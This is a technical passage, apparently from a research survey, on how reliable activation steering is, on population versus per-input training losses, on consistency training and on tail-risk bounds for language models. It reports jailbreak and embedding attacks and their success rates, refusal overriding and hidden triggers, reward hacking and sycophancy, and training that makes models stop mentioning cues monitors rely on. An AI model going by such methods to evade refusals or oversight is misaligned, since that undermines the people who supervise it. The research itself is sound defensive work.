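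All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. With 500 test inputs per dataset, sampling error is at most about 4.5 percentage points either way, too small to explain that range. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives more detail. The ranges in the table cover the seven prompt types.

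| Datasets | Average effect | Anti-steerable share |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29–43% |
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5–22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

The vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They still tended to work on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Correlations across individual inputs were much weaker, and some were negative. So which inputs move the wrong way depends partly on how the developer built the vector, and two vectors with similar average effects can fail on different inputs.

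*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also found, in tests of two models and five traits, that very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. It concludes that steering vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction. This is compatible with Braun's findings if it refers to average behaviour, since Braun also found a positive average effect.

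### Transfer to changed prompts

Developers often apply a steering vector to prompts unlike those they built it from. Tan and colleagues tested how well steering works in this case by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, sometimes with the system message and the user's message in conflict. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer under the changed ones, with a rank correlation between the two settings of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. On average, though, steering was less effective under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen.

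A vector also tended to transfer better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both, although the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between difference in behaviour and transfer success). Tan and colleagues consider this dependence on similar behaviour a problem because people often use steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

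The high correlations are between averages over whole datasets, so they don't show that steering worked on the same inputs in both settings. A dataset's average could be the same in both settings even if steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on a different third of the inputs in each.

### Why the same vector has opposite effects

The difference of means moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so the opposite effects must arise in the later layers. For a small push, they can be approximated by

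$$\Delta m(x)\approx\lambda\, s\cdot g(x)$$

where s is the steering vector, λ is its strength, and g(x) is the gradient, which states how fast the preference rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. Suppose s is (2, 1) and λ is 1. An input with gradient (1, 1) has an effect of 2 + 1 = 3. An input with gradient (1, −3) has an effect of 2 − 3 = −1, although its activation moved in exactly the same way.

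The gradient depends on the input and on which answer is intended. Swapping the intended answer with the other one reverses the sign of the gradient and therefore the sign of steering's effect. The average activations of two populations contain no information about that sign.

### Two geometric predictors

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work on a dataset. A developer can calculate both before steering.

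#### Agreement among the differences

For each training question, the program records one activation with the intended answer filled in and one with the other answer, then subtracts the second from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector.

| Two differences | Their average | Agreement |
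|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length, but in the bottom row they mostly cancel when averaged. When the lengths are equal, agreement is the length of the average divided by the length of one difference. In Braun's thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If the differences had equal lengths, agreement would be about 0.5 on the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 on the least steerable.

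Unlike the steering vector, agreement depends on which activations belong to the same question. Suppose the activations for the other answer lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and those for the intended answer at 1 and 11. If the pairs are 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, both differences are +1 and they agree perfectly. If the pairs are 0 with 11 and 10 with 1, the differences are +11 and −9, which point in opposite directions. The two cases have the same populations and the same steering vector (+1), but different couplings.

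#### Separation along the steering direction

The other predictor measures how far apart the two populations lie along the line through their averages. The program projects every activation onto this line and calculates the discriminability index

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions for the intended and the other answer, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. For two normal distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 4 means that they overlap by about 5%, and a d′ of 1 that they overlap by about 62%. If the populations overlap heavily, an activation's position on the line says little about which answer it goes with, so moving it along the line is less likely to change the answer.

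#### What the predictors leave open for one input

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and clearer separation were each correlated with larger average effects and smaller anti-steerable shares. A developer could use these two predictors to decide which behaviours are worth steering, but each gives only one number for a whole dataset. If a dataset resembles others with a 10% anti-steerable share, the developer can expect roughly 50 of 500 inputs to move the wrong way but can't tell which ones.

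A developer who knows the intended answer to a question could also calculate the cosine similarity for that question alone. The published correlations don't test whether this would predict the effect of steering on that question, and a relationship between datasets may not hold within one. Braun cautions that the correlations don't establish a cause. Both predictors may simply reflect whether the model represents a behaviour along a single direction.

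A close match along one direction does not guarantee success either. For one of the less steerable datasets, Braun projected the activations onto a direction chosen to best separate the two answers. Adding the steering vector made the activations for the other answer completely overlap those for the intended answer. But this match covers only one of 4,096 dimensions, and the activations were recorded after the model had read an answer. Test prompts stop before the answer, so their activations may not belong to either matched population.

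*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested the effect of matching a target activation more directly, by replacing a model's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt that made the task clear. Both this replacement and a steering vector scaled to the size of the natural change had almost no effect on the answer. A much larger vector did change the answer in both models tested. One plausible explanation is that later layers also use activations from other positions in the text, so the replaced activation doesn't determine the answer by itself. If so, the readability premise fails, and even a perfect match at this layer and position would not guarantee the right answer.

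### When a change in preference changes the answer

The anti-steerable share counts changes in preference, which need not change the answer. Suppose the model always chooses the answer with the higher logit.

| Preference before | Effect | Preference after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2 | −2 | Wrong both times |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | Becomes right |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | Right both times |
| +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Becomes wrong |

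Two of these four inputs are anti-steerable, but only one answer changes from right to wrong. Another changes from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 50%. Therefore, although a third of inputs moved the wrong way in the Llama 2 experiments, the share of answers that steering made wrong could be much smaller.

The share also ignores the size of each effect, so an effect of −0.01 counts as much as one of −3. If a vector does almost nothing, about half of the inputs will show a slightly negative effect by chance. A share of 50% can therefore mean that steering is ineffective rather than harmful. This isn't always the explanation, because Tan and colleagues found separate negative clusters.

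These results don't refute the argument from the four premises, which concerns how the model behaves after steering. A preference that falls from +5 to +3 still gives the right answer. Also, the difference of means matches only the averages, so the premise of an exact match doesn't hold. But the results do show that a developer can't infer the effect on one input from a positive average effect. Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings extend to more flexible maps, such as Singh and colleagues' map, which also matches covariances.

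### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) reports the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction for some later but still small models. The paper's own method adjusts the steering strength according to how closely the prompt relates to the steering direction.

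| Model | Baseline | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.2% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.8% | 87.5% |

The newer models were not consistently more reliable than Llama 2. In a separate comparison on ten datasets, the adaptive method moved an average of 74% of prompts in the intended direction, compared with 49% for the difference of means. The method tries several steering strengths and measures how much each one changes the model's preference, so tuning it requires knowing the intended answers. Very strong steering improved the measured preferences further but made the text less coherent.

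Steering can work on nearly every input in some tasks. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used average activations to make models call a different software tool from the one they would have chosen. It counted switches on requests that had not contributed to the averages, relative to a reference total of 165 pairs of tools. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models switched in 8% of cases with 270 million parameters, 72% with 4 billion and 99% with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 8B switched in 76%. A failed switch isn't necessarily a move in the wrong direction, so these figures don't measure the share of anti-steerable inputs. They show that the low reliability on attitude questions doesn't carry over to every task.

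*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) steered four models towards implied meanings, such as reading "some" as "not all", and describes the shift as relatively homogeneous across items. This is not clear evidence of even effects, because the paper found no significant correlation between the items' order before and after steering. Adding the same amount to every item would have kept that order. Either the effects differed between items, or steering pushed the items so close together that small differences determined their order.

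#### Predicting the outcome for one prompt

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict the outcome of steering for individual prompts. They generated 1.4 million steered replies with Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model, whose labels agreed well with human ones, labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). Across all strengths, only 16% to 22% of replies with difference-of-means steering were successful. The strength that worked varied by concept and, to a lesser degree, by prompt.

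Their predictor compares the model's activations with and without steering during the first few tokens of a reply, then predicts whether the reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three outcomes and is 1 for perfect predictions, was about 0.8 for concepts from its training data and 0.72 for new ones. Unlike the geometric predictors, it provides information about a single input, but it requires running the steered model on that input and needed labelled outcomes for training. It identified over-steered replies most reliably and mistook 20% to 37% of successful replies for under-steered ones.

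Fan and colleagues didn't measure the share of inputs that were anti-steerable. They excluded prompts whose unsteered reply already contained the concept, so their figures can't include cases where steering removed it. An under-steered reply may come from an input that steering barely moved or one it moved the wrong way.

#### Studies that report averages

Many other recent results are averages, so we can't calculate the anti-steerable share from them. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives average scores for groups of behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did slightly better than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and much worse for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). The experiment on replaced activations described above calculated a change for each prompt but reported ratios of averages over 64 prompts per model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman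 and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models didn't improve and some got worse. This variation between models can exist with or without variation between inputs.

Results for transport and flow methods are also mostly averages. The toxicity rates of Rodríguez and colleagues and the accuracies of Li and colleagues don't show how many inputs got worse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that a method called StepODESteer had an average gain of −0.006 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.015 on Gemma-2-9B. An average this close to zero could mean that the method did almost nothing, or that gains on some prompts cancelled losses on others. The paper reports how much the gain varied between training samples, but not between prompts.

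These methods may also affect inputs unevenly. *IDEEA* (2026) pairs clusters of activations and chooses a direction for each token, because a single direction can push some inputs too far and others not far enough. More flexible maps can also make errors. Li and colleagues found that a few extremely large activations can dominate the training of a flow, which then fits ordinary activations poorly. In some regions the flow pushed activations away from the reference population, and some of their paths diverged towards infinity. Li and colleagues changed the training loss to give extreme values less weight, but a flow that fits well on average can still be wrong in a region with few training examples.

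## Training with a target for the population or for each input

Steering can make two populations match while moving some inputs the wrong way. Whether training corrects these errors depends on the loss, the number that training lowers. Some losses compare whole populations of representations, while others compare each input's representation with its own target and so rise whenever an input has the wrong representation.

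### The permutation test

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the representations that a model gives to inputs 1 to n during training. A population loss compares them with a set of reference representations r₁, …, rₙ:

$$L_{\text{pop}}=\Delta\bigl(\{z_1,\dots,z_n\},\{r_1,\dots,r_n\}\bigr)$$

Here Δ can be MMD, a Wasserstein distance or a measure based on a discriminator. A per-input loss needs a target tᵢ for each input i:

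$$L_{\text{ind}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert z_i-t_i\rVert^2$$

Now permute the representations, so that input i receives the one that belonged to input σ(i). The set of representations stays the same, so the population loss does not change. If every input was exactly on target before, the per-input loss rises from zero to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert t_{\sigma(i)}-t_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose that in the example of the 100 requests, the model refuses when its representation is 0 and answers when it is 10. The inverted model puts the harmful requests at 10 and the harmless ones at 0. Its population loss is zero, but its per-input loss is 100, because every request is 10 away from its target.

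*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses a population loss for a method called LinEAS. The method trains straight-line maps for all layers together, so that the activations of 32 toxic sentences resemble those of 32 non-toxic ones. Like Activation Transport, LinEAS pairs the values of each coordinate by rank. Its loss adds up the squared differences within these pairs, so it does not depend on which sentence produced which value.

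Permutations don't change the loss, but that doesn't make them likely. A straight-line map can only keep a coordinate's values in order, reverse them or merge them, so it can't scramble the sentences freely. A network whose weights can all change has more freedom, but it starts from representations that already differ between inputs in useful ways. If training does scramble them, the loss provides no correction.

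### GANPO: matching populations during preference training

Preference optimisation trains a language model on prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this change against a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model before this training, to discourage the trained model (the policy) from moving too far from the reference.

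In January 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, added a population loss to this training. Their method, GANPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. In the second, p_θ and p_ref are the distributions of the final-layer hidden states that the policy and the reference model compute for the same texts. A discriminator C estimates the divergence D by giving each representation h a score, which it compares with the other model's average:

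$$\tilde D(h)=\sigma\bigl(C(h)-\text{average score of the other model's representations}\bigr)$$

The function σ turns the difference into a probability that h comes from the reference model. The discriminator and the policy then train against each other, as in domain-adversarial training.

GANPO uses one discriminator for chosen responses and another for rejected ones, so it matches the two classes separately. Each discriminator is also trained on a second task. The one for chosen responses, for instance, learns to score the policy's representations of chosen responses above the reference model's representations of rejected ones. The discriminators therefore no longer estimate only the divergence in the formula.

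The reference population here includes the reference model's representations of rejected responses, so it isn't a collection of good behaviour. Jiang and colleagues rely on the preference loss for correctness and use the match to preserve the structure that the model acquired earlier. They trained two models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions. The table gives win rates corrected for response length. SimPO is a variant of DPO whose preference loss doesn't use a reference model.

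| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.79% | 32.34% |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.69% | 33.87% |
| SimPO | 36.03% | 48.31% |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.74% | 50.48% |

The gains range from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points and no single gain is convincing, although GANPO scored higher in all four comparisons. The difference was larger when sampling was more random. On a test of exact instruction-following, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20% as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, while GANPO's fell less. GANPO increased training time by less than 4% when added to DPO on Gemma, but by 50% when added to SimPO.

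#### What the discriminators receive

Whether GANPO matches conditional distributions depends on the discriminators' input. Each discriminator runs the whole sequence of hidden states for a text through a small Transformer and averages the result over positions before computing a score. It has no separate input for the prompt, but the hidden states for a response depend on the prompt before it, so they can carry information about both. A discriminator could therefore learn that a certain kind of response is unusual after a certain kind of prompt. To that extent, GANPO matches a joint distribution of prompts and responses.

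Swapping hidden states between texts can still leave the match unchanged. Suppose the policy gives each of two equally long texts the hidden states that the reference model gives to the other. The discriminators receive the same set of sequences, so their scores don't change. The preference loss would probably rise, because the model calculates the probability of each next token directly from these hidden states. So in GANPO it is the preference loss, with its chosen and rejected response for each prompt, that ties behaviour to individual inputs. The published results are averages over prompts, so we can't tell from them how many responses got worse.

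### Using the earlier model as the target

The policy and the reference model in GANPO process the same texts, so every representation in one has a natural counterpart in the other. A developer who fine-tunes a model can use such counterparts as targets:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h'(x_i)-h(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here h(xᵢ) is the representation of input xᵢ before training, and h′(xᵢ) is its representation during training. This constraint requires no human-written pairs, and swapping the representations of two inputs increases its value.

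In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with a fixed critic based on mean squared error, which presumably penalises every change to the responses. The length-corrected win rate on Gemma was 27.0%, slightly below the 27.8% of plain DPO. Such a penalty may be too strict when the aim is to change the responses. But a trained discriminator with a simpler architecture reached only 27.5%, so the result doesn't show that population losses are better in general.

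Keeping each representation in place makes more sense for inputs that the model already handles well. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines both kinds of loss. It adds to LinEAS a gate that determines how strongly to steer each token. For toxic sentences, which have no particular non-toxic counterpart, the loss compares populations. For a control set of harmless sentences, it penalises the squared distance between each sentence's activations with and without steering. Training with the population loss alone opened the gate almost fully for every input, because that loss included no penalty for steering harmless text.

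With settings that kept the loss of general ability small, the combined method lowered toxicity on Gemma-2-2B to 1.6%, from 6.5% with LinEAS alone. On two Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered toxicity from 9.8% to 5.2% and from 15.6% to 12.9%. A gate trained separately to classify activations as toxic or harmless did about as well, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which inputs to steer. Both versions learn this from labelled examples.

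#### The triplet loss

Defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) have a similar division of inputs. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, fine-tune a model on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples, each a prompt with a response. Let h be an example's representation in the original model, h′ its representation in the new one, and c the average new representation of the harmful examples in the current batch. With d as a distance and m as a margin, the losses for one harmless and one harmful example are

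$$L_{\text{harmless}}=\max\bigl(0,\ d(h,h')-d(h',c)+m\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\bigl(0,\ d(h',c)-d(h',h)+m\bigr)$$

A harmless example should stay closer to its original representation than to the average harmful representation, by at least a set margin. A harmful example should move away from its original representation and towards that average. A further term keeps the new model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's.

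The harmful examples all have the same target. If training succeeds completely, they all end up with the same representation, and permuting them changes nothing. This is fine as long as they all need the same response. But harmless requests need different answers, so each one has to keep its own representation.

An earlier method called circuit breakers only pushes harmful representations away from their old positions. Its loss for a harmful example is the cosine similarity between the old and new representations, or zero if that is negative. Suppose two harmful examples have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training swaps them. Both similarities are then zero, and so is the loss, although each example now has the other's old harmful representation. Real activations seldom lie at right angles to each other, but the example shows that moving a representation away from its old position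 doesn't guarantee that the new one is good.

Simko and colleagues tested these defences on Llama 3 8B. One attack searched for a harmful string of text. A stronger attack changed the numbers that the model converts its prompt into, which no ordinary user can do. The table shows the share of harmful behaviours for which the attack succeeded, as judged by one of two automated judges, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RepBend is another defence that works on representations.

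| Defence | Text attack (HarmBench judge) | Embedding attack (HarmBench judge) | Embedding attack (StrongREJECT judge) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

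The two judges disagree partly because the HarmBench judge tends to base its verdict on a response's opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. The triplet loss was the better defence by either measure, but the text attack covered only 80 behaviours. No successes in 80 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%. Simko and colleagues also warn that the model may produce incoherent text if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

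### Using a paired prompt as the target

The earlier model can't supply a target for an input it handles badly, but it may handle a slightly different version of that input well. A model that refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions may comply when the request is part of a story, and a model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when the user suggests a different one.

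Consistency training uses the response to the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped one, which contains the story or the suggestion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples a response y to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the activations instead:

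$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad L_{\text{ACT}}=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{layers, positions}}\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\text{init}}(x_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2$$

The activations h_init come from the model before training. ACT compares activations only over the identical text at the end of both prompts.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested what a perfect match of activations would achieve. They ran Gemma-2-2B on questions with a wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the clean version of each question. Replacing them at every layer and prompt position raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing them at a single layer raised it only to 65%. Even with each input's own clean activations at one layer, the model still often gave the suggested answer, because the suggestion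 influenced it by other routes.

BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). BCT did much better on jailbreaks: averaged over two sets of attacks, 5.7% succeeded after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. On one set, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But after BCT the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT. All the training pairs for this experiment were harmful requests, so no harmless request had a target of its own.

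BCT achieved these results even though the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts rose during training in a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B. ACT kept that distance small but hardly lowered the BCT loss. Matching the activations was therefore not necessary for better behaviour or equivalent to matching the responses.

### Using a counterfactual input as the target

*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026) introduced concept distributed alignment search (CDAS), which uses paired inputs for steering. The "distribution matching" in the title refers to matching a model's next-token probabilities for one particular input.

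1. The program runs the model on a base input b and on a counterfactual input c, which differs from b in the concept to be steered.
2. It takes the part of c's activation that lies along a learned direction and puts it in place of the same part of b's activation.
3. It compares the next-token probabilities of this altered run with those that the unaltered model gives for c, at every position of a desired response.
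4. Training adjusts the direction to reduce the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two.

The loss would normally rise if two base inputs exchanged their altered activations, because each input has its own c. The target gives a probability for every possible next token, so it allows more than one wording. In case studies, CDAS could override a model's refusals and neutralise a hidden trigger in its reasoning while preserving general abilities. On the steering benchmark AxBench, it didn't always beat methods trained on preferences.

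*Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) shows that the choice of c matters a great deal. Suppose b is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where C is correct. In c, the same question has options E to H in a different order, and F is correct. A developer wants to transfer only the *position* of the right answer, so the altered run should choose the second option of b, which is B. But B isn't an option in c, so the model gives it a very low probability there. The probabilities under c therefore give almost no guidance towards choosing B.

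Bao's tests on Gemma-2-2B support this. For the answer letter, CDAS produced the expected result in 89% and 93% of cases on two sets of questions, averaged over layers. For the answer's position, the rates were 63% and 42%, compared with 77% and 76% for an older method trained with the correct labels.

### What pairs guarantee

Training on pairs of inputs and targets fixes the coupling on the training inputs. It also gives a better bound on how often the model behaves badly than matching the population does. Suppose the average squared distance between an input's representation and its own target is L on fresh inputs from the same population. By Markov's inequality, at most a share L/m² of inputs have representations at a distance of m or more from their targets. If L is 0.01 and m is 0.5, this share is at most 4%. If each target is right for its input, and every representation less than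 m from its target leads to good behaviour, then the model behaves badly on at most 4% of inputs.

The bound resembles the earlier Wasserstein bound, W/m, but doesn't require the readability premise because each input has its own target. It still limits only the average failure rate.

#### The counterpart has to be good

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues note that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and for their jailbreak experiments they kept only harmful requests that the model refused when given the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in various ways, then applied ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points.

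| Bad behaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broadly harmful advice after narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of the 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7, which could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to the starting models, which often already gave sycophantic responses to clean prompts. The large reductions in other rows show that a bad starting model doesn't always lead to worse results. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviours that vary a lot between situations and strengthens those that are stable.

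#### New kinds of input

A pair also sets no target for inputs unlike those in training. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models with BCT to ignore one kind of misleading cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on harder questions with six kinds of cue. BCT worked on the kind used in training. On the other five, it also helped Llama 3.1 8B, but its average effect on GPT OSS 20B was indistinguishable from no training. This was mainly because, when the conversation already contained a wrong answer from the model, BCT made GPT OSS 20B *more* likely to stick to that answer.

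### When several answers are good

Paired examples are often unavailable. A developer can collect toxic and polite comments, but no particular polite comment is the right counterpart of a given insult. The later version of *LinEAS* lists needing only a little unpaired data as one aim of such methods, and 32 sentences of each kind were enough to reduce toxicity substantially.

A single target can also exclude good alternatives. Suppose representations near 2 and near 8 both lead to good answers to some question, and the training data include both. The squared distance is lowest at their average, 5, which may lead to a bad answer. A population loss allows some inputs to go to 2 and others to 8. This helps if either answer suits every input, but if each suits only some inputs, the loss also allows inputs to go to the wrong one.

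Imran and colleagues found a less obvious drawback of a single target. A clean prompt contains no misleading cue, so the model's response to it never mentions one. BCT therefore trains the model not to mention the cue when responding to the wrapped prompt. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often on questions where it still changed their answer, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

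Their alternative, rate matching, compares distributions separately for each question. It samples 128 responses to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one, and calculates how often each set gives the answer that the cue suggests. If p is the rate with the cue and p_ref the rate without it, a response to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. Apart from a general penalty for drifting from the starting model, the wording and the reasoning are free to vary.

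Swapping two responses to the same prompt leaves the rate unchanged, as with a population loss. But the method doesn't let an error on one question cancel an error on another. Imran and colleagues point out that a cue could change the answer to every question and still leave the overall rate unchanged, if it moved half the answers towards the suggested option and the rest away from it.

Rate matching reduced the influence of the training cue less than BCT did. On the five other kinds of cue, it did as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT OSS 20B, and neither model mentioned those cues significantly less often. GPT OSS 20B did mention the training cue less often, so rate matching can still make a model mention a cue less. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 pairs for BCT, but it required generating more than 16,000 responses to those questions.

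## Rare inputs, changed inputs and guarantees for each input

Setting a target for each training input does not determine behaviour on other inputs. The argument that matching behaviour across a population implies good behaviour on a single input assumes that the inputs in use come from that population. Developers have little control over this, because users decide what to send.

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Comparing populations of activations doesn't help, because a difference of one part in a million is far smaller than the sampling error.

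If the failing input later makes up 1% of the traffic, the model fails 10,000 times as often, although it responds to every input as before. An attacker who knows the input can send it every time.

### Ordinary changes that make rare failures common

Heavy use turns rare failures into regular ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, produce an average of one harmful response a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events nobody observed during development will become prominent in use.

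Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small safety-trained models. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled responses with the one each model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The table covers four of the models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
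|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the responses, and some of its labels may be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the last column. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo are lower, so its false-alarm rate is probably well below that, at least for those models.

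Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording, and the highest estimate among the 25 paraphrases was 19%. No attacker had optimised the wording. The tests of steering vectors on changed prompts showed that defences can also weaken when the wording changes.

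### Density-ratio bounds

A developer can still guarantee something about changed inputs by limiting how much more likely any of them can become. Let D be the matched population of inputs and D′ the new one. Suppose that for some number k,

$$D'(A)\ \le\ k\,D(A)\quad\text{for every set of inputs } A$$

If the model fails with probability p on inputs from D, it fails with probability at most kp on inputs from D′. If p is one in a million and k is 100, this bound is one in 10,000. A total variation distance of 0.01 between D and D′ gives a much weaker bound of about one in 100, because the model may fail on all of the 1% that changed.

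| Change in the inputs | Total variation distance | Smallest valid k | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic moves to a fixed 1% of the old traffic | 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% of traffic moves to the failing input | 0.01 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| An attacker sends only the failing input | Almost 1 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The change in the top row is large in total variation but does less harm than the small change in the row below. If p is exactly zero, kp is also zero for every finite k. An exact guarantee for almost every input therefore still holds when some inputs become more or less common, as long as none of the new traffic comes from a set that previously had probability zero.

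A valid k is hard to find. Samples can't establish one, because the ratio may be largest on inputs too rare to appear in them. The ratio also multiplies over the length of a text. If each of 100 tokens can become 1.1 times as likely given the ones before it, the whole text can become about 13,800 times as likely. The bound is most useful when a developer can build a limit on the ratio into the system, which is easier for the system's own actions than for its users' requests.

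#### Quantilizers

Quantilizers apply such a limit to actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed them in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The paper addresses agents that always choose the highest-scoring action, which can do serious damage if the score leaves out something their operators care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

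A quantilizer starts with a reference population of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share q. This makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference population, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% makes an action at most 100 times as likely (k = 100). Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions and the one with the highest score is a disaster. An agent that maximises the score always picks the disaster, while this quantilizer picks it 1% of the time.

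The guarantee depends on how rare disasters are in the reference population, and it covers only a single choice. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each with k = 100, can make a particular sequence 10^20 times as likely, so it would need to choose whole plans at once to keep the guarantee.

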